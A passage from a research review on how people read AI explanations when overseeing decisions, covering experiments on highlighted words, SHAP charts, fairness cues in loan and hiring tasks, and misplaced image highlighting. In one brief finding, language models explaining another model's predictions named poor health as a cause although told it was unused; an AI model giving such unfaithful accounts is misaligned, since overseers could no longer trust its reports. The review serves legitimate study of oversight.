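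When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Compared with no explanation, bar charts raised the odds of switching by an estimated factor of 4.9, and written descriptions of the scores raised them by 6.5. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the groups shown these formats took part in a later round and used a different AI than the group without explanations. Participants with no experience of AI who saw a written description followed the AI almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

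People may look at an explanation without changing their decision. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people who received AI advice about shift plans. Explanations drew their gaze but did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice, and three participants missed them entirely. Time spent on the explanations reduced the time spent on the shift plan itself, which people needed to check the advice.

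## Experiments on how people read the size of a score

An overseer who studies an explanation carefully may still misread the size of a score. The summing strategy in *CoAX* uses the displayed scores, but a loan officer who sees employment's +0.10 as larger than it is will get a different total. Several experiments have tested for such errors by showing people scores and asking what they see.

### Highlighted words

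In the 2022 experiment *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 50 crowdworkers read 150 short sentences from English reviews. The researchers told them that an AI had judged whether each sentence was positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced its judgment more. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

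The scores were random and differed between participants, so long words were no more likely than short words to have a strong colour. If participants still rated long words higher, the scores could not be the reason.

Colour strength had by far the largest effect on ratings. Going from the palest colour to the strongest moved a rating by roughly ten units on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Five other properties also affected ratings, each by about one unit at most. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking AI, and with 60 English speakers and scores from a real model.

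| Did it affect the ratings? | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotional tone of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |

In the first experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suspect the rise came from the larger patch of colour behind longer words. Participants also gave emotional words higher ratings, as if they were partly judging what mattered to themselves. One participant gave a full stop only a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would matter.

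The effect of rank is the most relevant to stability. A word of a given colour seemed less important when other words in the sentence had stronger colours. So if a second run of the explanation method changed only the other words' scores, the first word could look less important even though its own score had stayed the same. But this effect did not appear in the German experiment, so it is less certain than the effect of word length.

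No shade of red has a single correct rating, so the experiments can show that irrelevant properties shifted people's ratings, but not how far any one rating was from the truth.

### Two attempts at correction

The researchers also tested two remedies on the 60 people who saw real scores. Each person rated 50 sentences with the original colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with a bar for each word. For the adjusted colours, the researchers predicted from the first experiment which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the colours of those words paler or stronger to compensate. The bars had a visible minimum and maximum and stood apart from the text, so a long word got no more space than a short one.

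Bars eliminated the effect of word length. Adjusted colours eliminated the drift in ratings over the session but introduced a new word-length effect that distorted ratings as much as the old one. Neither removed the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected bars to. People apparently compared each bar with its neighbours even when they could have compared it with the marked maximum.

Experts may dislike bars under text. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type of study, with an AI's suggestion and highlighting. For systematic reviews, the experts rated bars 1.75 out of 5 for helpfulness and shaded backgrounds 2.58. They also found bars the most frustrating format. The study measured the experts' preferences, so they may still have read bars more accurately than shaded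 backgrounds.

### The influence of neighbouring words

People read "New York" as a unit, but a saliency map can give its two words very different scores. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how important the next one seems. They used the same 1–7 question with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking AI. Sixty-four crowdworkers saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores. The analysis controlled for the rated word's colour, length and the other properties from the 2022 work.

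With random scores, a strong colour on "New" tended to make "York" seem more important too. When neighbouring words did not form a phrase, a strong colour on one made the other seem less important. Psychologists call the first pattern assimilation and the second contrast.

The details are less certain than the general finding. Two of the three significant effects with random scores had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. With SHAP scores, the only significant effect came from the word on the right within a phrase, which had shown no effect with random scores. The influence of neighbours was also modest with random scores, at about one unit or less on the fitted scale, but reached roughly two and a half units with SHAP scores. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that such effects exist and do not assume that the same effects occur in other settings.

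They did confirm the effect of word length with both kinds of scores. Across the two projects, it appeared in all five sets of ratings that used ordinary highlighting, which makes it the best-established distortion here.

### Three charts of the same SHAP scores

Tables of features avoid the problem of word length, but designers still have to choose a chart. A bar chart gives each feature its own bar, with positive and negative scores pointing in opposite directions. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, leading from the average prediction to the final one. A force plot puts all the scores in a single strip, where the positive and negative scores meet at the prediction.

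*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three charts in two experiments with 546 people in total, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw a model's price predictions for two houses, each explained with a different chart. The researchers varied which chart went with which house and which came first. For each chart, participants answered two questions about the size of scores, four about their signs and three about additivity, meaning how scores combine into a total.

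The figures below come from the researchers' statistical model of the first experiment, which had 267 participants. They show the estimated chance that a typical participant answered correctly, averaged over the order of the charts.

| | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Waterfall plots show directly how scores add up, but participants did not do clearly better on additivity with them than with bar charts. They did slightly better only when they saw the waterfall plots second. With force plots, they did worse on size and additivity, mainly when they saw those plots first. In the second experiment, 279 people used redesigned waterfall and force plots but showed no clear improvement. Familiarity with charts made little difference, and people who knew more about AI did slightly worse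 overall.

People could answer the questions about size from the ranking of the features, without judging how large each score was, because they only had to pick the most important feature or one among the top or bottom three. No question tested whether people saw a score of 0.30 as three times a score of 0.10. The additivity questions came closer to testing this, because one was about the combined effect of two features.

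The low results for sign are also easy to misread, because someone could read every sign correctly and still get one of the four questions wrong. Two of the questions asked which features had a positive or negative effect, or which ranked highest among them. The third asked what would happen if the model ignored a feature, and the fourth asked what would happen if the feature's value rose. The correct answer to the fourth was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP score does not show the effect of changing a feature, but 91% expected the price to go up or down. One additivity question was also hard for reasons unrelated to the chart. It asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a given level, and many people gave a larger set than necessary. The main results held when the researchers left out this question and the fourth sign question.

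Another comparison suggests that the choice between such charts matters less than whether a display shows scores at all. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 438 people, most of them not experts in machine learning, one of six displays explaining a model's loan decisions. The displays that included scores all showed the same ones in the same order. Participants were asked what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards each outcome. Average comprehension scores were 41.2 for LIME's bar chart, 39.7 for waterfall plots and 38.7 for force plots. Displays that stated the size and direction of each feature's effect averaged 39.0, compared with 23.5 for those that left people to infer them.

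### Heatmaps, bars and the sense of predictability

A format can also affect how well people think they understand a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure this. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and their average rating is their score for perceived predictability.

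The researchers then used the questionnaire in an experiment with 200 crowdworkers, in eight groups of 25. The AI classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a fixed score for each word. The explanations showed the sizes of the scores the AI actually used, but not their signs. Some groups saw the scores as coloured highlighting, some saw them as bars, and some didn't see them at all. Half of the groups in each format could also type in their own sentences and see the result. Everyone studied the same 20 reviews, then predicted the AI's output for 20 new sentences and filled in the questionnaire.

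Among people who did not try their own sentences, those with highlighting rated the AI about 0.3 points more predictable than those with bars, after adjusting for other ratings, including trust. Yet they were no better at forward simulation. Compared with no explanation, highlighting raised the share of correct predictions by an estimated 5 percentage points and bars by 4, but neither gain was statistically significant. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Highlighting was also associated with lower self-reported trust than bars were.

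Schuff and colleagues cannot tell whether highlighting made people overconfident or bars made them too cautious. They suggest that people may underestimate scores shown as bars because they treat values inside a bar as more likely than values just above it. They did not ask participants about individual scores, so they could not test this.

Two further groups saw no explanations and used a version of the AI with random noise added to its word scores. They predicted its answers correctly less often, by about 15 percentage points with moderate noise and 17 with strong noise, but rated the AI just as predictable, even though the examples included repeated sentences to help people notice inconsistent answers. Across all 200 participants, the simple correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. After accounting for trust and other factors, people who rated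 the AI as more predictable did make somewhat better predictions. An overseer's confidence that they can predict a system is therefore poor evidence that it behaves consistently.

### From a misread score to a decision

None of these experiments tested whether a misread score led someone to accept or reject an AI's output. The effect of a misreading on the decision depends on how the person uses the scores and how close the case is. If the loan officer reads employment's +0.10 as +0.16, the officer's total rises from +0.25 to +0.31 and still favours the applicant. If debt had scored −0.52, the true total would be −0.05, and the same error would raise the officer's total to +0.01. An officer who decides by whether the total is positive or negative would then decide for the applicant instead of against.

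If every bar looks a fifth longer than it is, the misreading makes no difference even in close cases, because the ranking stays the same and the total keeps its sign. Word length is more troubling because it affects how people read some features and not others, so it can change their apparent order.

People may also read the same chart differently when they have to act on it. In the 2020 experiment *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, online participants used charts of uncertain quantities to estimate the size of an effect and make decisions. The charts that produced the least biased estimates did not necessarily produce the best decisions, and many people switched strategies partway through. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) reports two experiments with 601 people in which decisions were more accurate than the equivalent judgements, the opposite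 of earlier findings. The differences were not large, and neither project used AI explanations, but the results of both are a reason not to infer people's decisions from their ratings.

Understanding a display better can also change people's attitudes for reasons that have little to do with the size of any one score. In the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, people who understood the displays better trusted the model slightly less (correlation −0.28). The model favoured men, and comprehension no longer predicted trust once the researchers accounted for how biased people thought the model was. Participants rated their trust but did not decide any applications, so the study did not test whether those who noticed the bias would have overridden the model.

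## Experiments on whether a particular feature appears in the explanation

The loan study by Kaufman and colleagues did not establish whether people who notice a model's bias go on to override it. Researchers can test this by changing which features an explanation shows and counting the overrides. The set of top features is an obvious part to vary because data scientists call it the most critical information. Most of the experiments use gender or race, because many people object to a model that relies on either.

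### Gendered or task-relevant words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 lay people, recruited online, to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighting on job-related words such as "research" and "students", and the third saw highlighting on gendered words such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The colour showed which occupation a word favoured, and its strength showed how much the word mattered.

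The highlights came from two real models, one limited to 543 job-related words and the other to 214 words that predicted a person's gender. The researchers picked biographies for which both models made the same recommendation, with similar probabilities and similar numbers of highlighted words, so the highlighting probably caused any difference between the two groups' decisions. But the researchers swapped the whole set of words, so the experiment can't show the effect of listing a single feature.

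| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1–5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

People who saw gendered words rated the AI as much less fair and overrode it more often than people who saw job-related words. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports a difference in overrides of 4.5 percentage points, or roughly two extra overrides for every three participants. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

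The choice of biographies helps explain why. The AI was right about eight of the 14, so someone who always followed it would have scored 57.1%, about the same as each group. It mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors, so all six of its mistakes matched gender stereotypes. Six of its correct recommendations also matched the stereotypes, so someone who overrode all 12 stereotypical recommendations would have corrected six mistakes but introduced six others, again scoring 57.1%. With easier biographies, the AI would be right more often, so overriding it in this way would probably lower accuracy.

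The overrides did change how mistakes were divided between women and men. Without highlighting, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlighting halved this gap, partly because people made more such mistakes about men. Job-related highlighting widened the gap. An employer who tracked only the gap would see an improvement with gendered highlighting, although people had become no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

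Schoeffer and colleagues also found that participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. The extra overrides were split about equally between good and bad ones. Participants rated fairness after making their decisions, so the comparison can't establish that feelings of unfairness caused the overrides.

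In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 47 experts' trust in a bail model depended on whether race and gender appeared in its explanation, so people with legal expertise may also react to this cue.

### When the explanation shows only a proxy

Banks in the United States cannot legally use gender to decide on loans, but a model can still use a proxy, which is a feature correlated with gender, such as attendance at a women's college. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared what people notice when a model uses gender directly with what they notice when it uses a proxy.

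The 350 participants were American crowdworkers, not loan officers. Each saw a model's predictions for 20 applicants for small loans, in two rounds of ten, and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The profiles gave the applicant's gender or university, but not both. The researchers had added these features to real loan records so that women in the data were more likely to repay late, and the models learned this pattern. In each round, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

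Some participants also saw a bar chart of signed scores. All the profiles included gender, but the chart also showed that the model had used it, and in which direction. Participants who saw the chart often wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, while those who didn't see it rarely mentioned gender when they justified a decision.

The table shows the effect of adding the chart in the first round, before anyone had mentioned bias. Acceptance means the participant predicted on-time repayment.

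| Effect of adding the chart | Gender in the profile | University in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1–5) | −0.89 | No clear change |
| People who cited unfairness as a reason to disagree | +33 points | No clear change |
| Acceptance rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Acceptance rate for men | No clear change | No clear change |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

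People accepted fewer women whether the chart showed gender or only the university, but they recognized the unfairness only when it showed gender. Some who saw only the university adopted the model's view of the colleges. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People without the chart relied on their own ideas of which colleges were prestigious.

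Estimated accuracy rose by 4 points when the explanation included gender and by 2 points when it included university. But the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment outcomes, so a decision that followed the model's bias could count as more accurate.

The results for gender seem to conflict with those of Schoeffer and colleagues, whose participants resisted the stereotypes when they saw gendered words. This may be because those participants saw only gendered words, and so had no acceptable reason to follow a recommendation. The loan chart showed gender beside loan size, occupation and other ordinary features, so a participant could object to the use of gender and still find enough reason in the other bars to agree with the model. Neither experiment tested this explanation. A direct test would use the same chart for all participants but hide the gender bar from half of them.

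Some people also failed to discount a feature they had reason to distrust. One participant, who already knew about the model's bias, agreed that a female applicant would repay late because she had "more negatives than positives". Without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

### What disclosing the bias changed

Between the two rounds, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model's acceptance rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men. They added that this ratio should be at least 80%, a threshold from US anti-discrimination rules. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The others read only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcodes for race.

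Among people who did not see the bar chart, being told only that the model was biased had no significant effect. Those who also learned about the colleges rated the model as less fair, but their decisions did not clearly become more balanced between women and men. They knew that the model was biased but could not see how much the college had counted for a given applicant.

People with the chart responded more.

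| Change after disclosure, with the chart | Gender: bias disclosed | University: bias disclosed | University: bias and link to gender disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1–5) | No clear change | −0.43 | −0.66 |
| People who cited unfairness as a reason to disagree | No clear change | No clear change | +22 points |
| Acceptance rate for women | +8 points | +7 points | +10 points |
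| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | No clear change | +0.10 | +0.16 |

Disclosure seems mainly to have undone the effect of the chart. People who had both the chart and a disclosure were more aware of the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were no more balanced. The gains may also be overstated because every group had some disclosure in the second round, so practice, or the survey questions about fairness after the first round, could explain part of the change. In every condition, though, participants made more balanced decisions than the model would have made alone.

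Later work confirms that people easily miss a bias nobody points out. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) ran a simulated hiring task in which the AI's advice favoured one gender. Some participants also saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give different advice. Participants followed the advice 70% of the time, and only 8 of 294 noticed the bias.

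### Explanations with random scores

People might respond to the presence of an explanation and pay little attention to which features it contains. To test this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some participants a placebo, a bar chart with random scores, in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*.

The 796 participants, recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices and judged which would be more accurate in the real world. This is more like deciding to approve a system than deciding to accept one output. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice.

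Each person made ten comparisons with one kind of explanation, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The explanations were the placebo, SHAP scores, and the coefficients of two kinds of linear model, ridge and lasso. Half of the design used 19 numerical features, and the other half added eight more, most of them categorical.

| Correct choices | Random scores | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
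| With 19 features | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| With 27 features | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Both together | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

Random scores can't help anyone find the better model, so something else must explain the 60.2%. Participants could also see each model's error on the listing. Someone who always picked the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the placebo results. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used this shortcut, but they call it speculation, and their instructions had warned against it.

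The placebo is therefore a better baseline than 50%. SHAP scores beat it by about 9 points with 27 features but only 3 with 19. Ridge coefficients fell more than 13 points below it with 27 features, which suggests that people sometimes relied on real scores instead of a more useful number on the same screen. So the contents of an explanation mattered, but they didn't always help. The comparison between methods is less reliable, because the ridge and lasso explanations described different models from the SHAP ones. Since everyone saw some kind of chart, the experiment can't show the effect of simply having an explanation.

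The researchers also varied how many of the top features the chart showed, from 1 to 19, and found no evidence that the number affected people's choices in this task.

The amount of information can matter more when people judge single cases. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It used only race and gender, but none of the displays showed this. Each of the 83 online participants judged eight candidates. The fullest display added true information that did not reveal how the model worked: accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's position on every feature, and similar past candidates.

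People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Only three participants even partly identified what drove the predictions. Correll and colleagues had no group that saw scores for race and gender, so their experiment can't show how much a faithful list would have helped. It does show that a long list of a candidate's characteristics can lead people to assume that the model used them all.

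### Judging the system and judging one output

An overseer who objects when gender appears in an explanation may be right to object to the system. If a bank is not allowed to use gender, one faithful explanation that gives gender a score is enough to show a breach, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The person who approves the system can then reject it or send it back. A loan officer reviewing one application can only override that one output, so they need to know whether it is wrong.

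A listed feature helps overseers decide when to override a model only if the model is wrong more often when the explanation lists that feature. Even then, overriding every such decision can do harm. Suppose a bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and age appears among the top three features for 40 of them. The model is wrong about 12 of those 40 and about 8 of the other 60. Overriding all 40 decisions would correct 12 but make the other 28 wrong.

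| | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in the top three | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Age not in the top three | 60 | 8 | 13% |

Here, age is a real warning sign because it more than doubles the error rate. But an officer who overrode all 40 outputs would correct 12 and make 28 correct ones wrong, so correct decisions would fall from 80 to 64. When there are only two possible answers, overriding every flagged output improves accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong. The officer would do better to recheck the income and debts of those 40 applicants.

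The cue was even weaker in the experiment with biographies. People in the gendered group saw gendered words highlighted in every biography, so they could not use the highlighting alone to tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers.

An overseer can learn even less from the absence of a sensitive feature. The loan model that used university discriminated without any access to gender. Conversely, Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which including a sensitive feature left a disadvantaged group better off. Small changes in the scores can also determine whether age appears in the top-k set at all.

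A feature's appearance in a written explanation may not show that the model used it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined language models that put another model's predictions into words. The language models mentioned protected attributes in only 1.1–6.8% of cases. Outside one dataset about students, 45 of 46 mentions were disclaimers that the predictive model had not used the attribute, so an overseer who only scanned for the word "gender" would react to the wrong explanations. In the student dataset, some language models presented poor health as a cause of the prediction, although they had been told that the predictive model had not used health.

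Overseers can still sometimes reduce bias across a group of people. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), shortlists that recruiters made from an AI's recommendations scored 0.791 on a measure of gender fairness, while the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. This result concerns oversight in general, not the effect of listing a feature.

An explanation can also show the AI's bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 lay people in the United States decided whether to grant or deny parole. In one condition, a chart showed how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and how much each feature contributed to that bias. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. Accuracy stayed near 60% with or without the advice and charts, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and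 white candidates fell from 26.6 points without AI to 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with both advice and the chart.

This improvement may not be real. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. A person with no bias who was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Chance could therefore account for the whole decline in the gap, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results.

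## Experiments on where an image or signal is highlighted

A saliency map shows which region of a photograph influenced a prediction but doesn't list features, so the viewer has to work out what in that region mattered. If an AI is estimating a person's age and the map highlights the wall behind them, something seems wrong with either the model or the map. Researchers have deliberately moved the highlighting to see whether people react.

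### Faces with the highlighting in the wrong place

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 crowdworkers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups also saw an AI's guess, and some saw one of three kinds of saliency map with it. The normal maps came from the model that made the guess and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. The spurious maps came from a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, and often marked the background as well as the face. The random maps were blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any model. The same model made the AI's guesses for every group, so the three groups with maps differed only in which kind they saw.

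| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and AI's guess | 8.4 | – |
| The same with a normal map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same with a spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same with a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the AI's guess reduced the average error by about a year and a half. Adding a map of any type made no statistically significant difference. The average error was 8.0 years with normal maps and 8.4 with the guess alone, but another group also reached 8.0 without a map, after the researchers introduced the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat and gave it a cartoon portrait.

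Chu and colleagues measured trust as agreement, using how close each person's guess came to the AI's. They again found no significant differences between the maps, but their data don't rule out a real effect. Random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the AI's, and normal maps could have moved them up to 1.1 years closer. A change of either size would have been 30–40% of the usual gap.

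Some participants noticed the misplaced highlighting and accepted the guess anyway. One wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognizing faces, but "the ages sounds mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Others dismissed the map if it marked nothing that seemed relevant to age. The ratings in the table are harder to interpret because participants rated whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable in a single question. A high rating could therefore mean only that a participant found the map easy to understand, even if it highlighted a wall.

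In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) suggests that even the normal maps did not help because people already know to look at wrinkles when they judge age. They find it hard to turn wrinkles into an age in years, and a map of where the wrinkles are doesn't help with that.

### Relevance as a sign of a correct answer

Other evidence shows that people do draw conclusions from where an image is highlighted. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) studied an AI that answers questions about pictures, such as "What kind of truck is this?" Participants saw a picture and a question and predicted whether the AI would answer correctly. Some also saw a map of the regions the AI had weighted most.

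The researchers scored each map's relevance by comparing it with a record of where humans had looked to answer the same question. Participants expected a correct answer more often when the map was more relevant. But relevance was almost no guide to whether this AI was right, averaging 0.32 for its correct answers and 0.31 for its wrong ones. In the truck example, the map highlighted the truck, but the AI answered "pickup" when the right answer was "dump".

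The researchers then built a second kind of map, which they called an error map. They trained another network to predict when the AI would fail, and highlighted the regions that pointed towards failure. They showed the error map beside one of two improved versions of the ordinary map.

| Correct predictions | AI was right | AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
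| Ordinary map | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| First improved map with error map | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Second improved map with error map | 65.2% | 55.1% | 60.1% |

People predicted the AI's success no better with the ordinary map than without it. Both combinations that included an error map raised overall accuracy by about three points, mostly because people recognized more of the failures. Since these groups saw two new maps at once, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the error map.

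These maps could be useful without being faithful. Ray and colleagues devised a score for how well a map's relevance separates right answers from wrong ones, then tested whether it could be gamed. They put a blob in the centre of the picture whenever the second network predicted success and used a random map whenever it predicted failure. This scored far higher than any of their real maps, although it showed nothing about how the AI had reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a similar system, which highlights punctuation whenever its output is wrong.

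Chu and colleagues' findings are compatible with Ray and colleagues' if people rely on the map when they have little other information. The people guessing ages could compare the AI's estimate with the face. The people predicting the AI's success had no answer to judge, so the map was their only information about what the AI had done with that picture.

### Moving the highlighting by a measured amount

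People can often see the right region of a photograph for themselves, which makes it hard to tell how much a misplaced highlight matters. Baer and colleagues therefore used artificial curves in their 2026 experiment. Each curve was a random wiggle of 200 points, with a 30-point feature added at a random place. The feature was a peak if the simulated AI called the curve "Class A" and a valley if it called it "Class B". People could not pick out the added feature by eye because the wiggle already had peaks and valleys of about the same size.

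Coloured highlighting showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve under the colour and learn what determined the AI's class. They practised on 20 curves, with feedback after each guess, and then predicted the AI's class for 20 more without feedback. The 200 participants were adults in the UK and US with at least a bachelor's degree.

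The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of overlap between the highlighting and the true feature. At every level, they added some noise to make the highlighting look realistic. At 100%, the highlighting covered the feature exactly, apart from this noise. At 70%, they shifted it about nine points left or right, so it missed part of the feature and covered some of the meaningless wiggle beside it. The colours looked equally convincing at every level.

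| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Forward simulation was clearly worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at full overlap. The result at 85% overlap was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and data consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided beforehand that a loss of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter, and they could neither confirm nor rule out a loss of that size.

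Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and the researchers ruled out an additional loss of 10 points. They interpret the pattern as a threshold between 100% and 70%. But people at 70% were already within five points of guessing, so they had little accuracy left to lose. A steady decline that fell close to guessing by about 70% would look much the same.

The average for full overlap combines very different scores, since 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right while many of the others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Misplaced highlighting therefore seems to have stopped people from working out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

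The shape of the feature may explain why losing 30% of it did so much damage. A peak rises and then falls, so highlighting that slides to the right covers mostly the fall, and highlighting that slides to the left covers mostly the rise. For a valley, it is the reverse. Someone who sees a highlighted fall therefore can't tell whether it belongs to a peak or a valley, and feedback from 20 practice curves will seem inconsistent. Many participants did describe the AI's rule in terms of trends or other irrelevant properties.

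The group at 85% named the rule about as often as the group with full overlap, but seems to have had more trouble using it. Among people who named the rule, 12 of 14 in the full-overlap group got at least 16 curves right, compared with 8 of 17 in the 85% group. These numbers are small, and the researchers warn that brief written answers are hard to classify.

Because every group saw some highlighting, results near 50% could mean either that badly placed highlighting is useless or that it distracts people from something they would otherwise have found. The wiggle disguised the feature so well that people with no highlighting might also have been close to guessing.

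### What people can see without the map

When people judge age from photographs of faces, they know where signs of age appear, so they can ignore a highlight on the wall. They can also estimate the age without the AI. Participants had neither advantage with the artificial curves, because nobody knew beforehand what separated Class A from Class B. A misplaced highlight therefore left them with no guide to the right region.

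Most overseers are somewhere between these extremes. If the highlighting on the loan officer's balance curve fell a few days after the large transfer in March, the officer would probably still connect it to the transfer. An engineer who reviews vibration readings from an unfamiliar machine may not know enough to make such a connection, and could assume that the highlighted stretch is the part that matters.

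In the experiment with curves, the simulated AI was always right by definition, so participants never had to decide whether to overrule it. An overseer who misreads the highlighted region may still decide correctly by using other information on the screen, such as the AI's answer and its confidence.

### Misplaced, missing and extra boxes

People can often tolerate a misplaced mark if they can see the object it belongs to. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024), crowdworkers counted the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs, with about 36 people in each group. Some saw red boxes that supposedly came from an automatic detector. These boxes let us compare misplaced marks directly with a wrong number of marks, although they were the detector's output rather than an explanation of it.

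The researchers made the errors themselves. In one version, they moved every box until it had an "intersection over union" of 0.5 with the correct one. This common measure divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. For two boxes of equal size, a value of 0.5 means that they share two-thirds of their area:

(2/3) / (1 + 1 − 2/3) = 0.5

In other versions, the researchers doubled the number of boxes by adding extra ones at random places, or removed half of the correct ones.

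| Boxes shown | Average counting error | Seconds per photograph | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Correct | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Shifted | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| Extra boxes added | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half of the boxes removed | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |

Shifting the boxes did not significantly change accuracy or self-reported trust. With groups of this size, shifting could still have lowered trust by up to about nine points, but extra boxes lowered it by 35 points and missing boxes by 40. People trusted the system much less when half the boxes were missing, even though they still counted better with it than with no boxes at all.

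The overlap of two-thirds is close to the 70% at which people in the experiment with curves did little better than guess. The results probably differ because people counting fish need the right number of boxes, and a box that is slightly off still counts as one fish. De Witte and colleagues suggest that participants may have counted boxes without paying much attention to their exact position.

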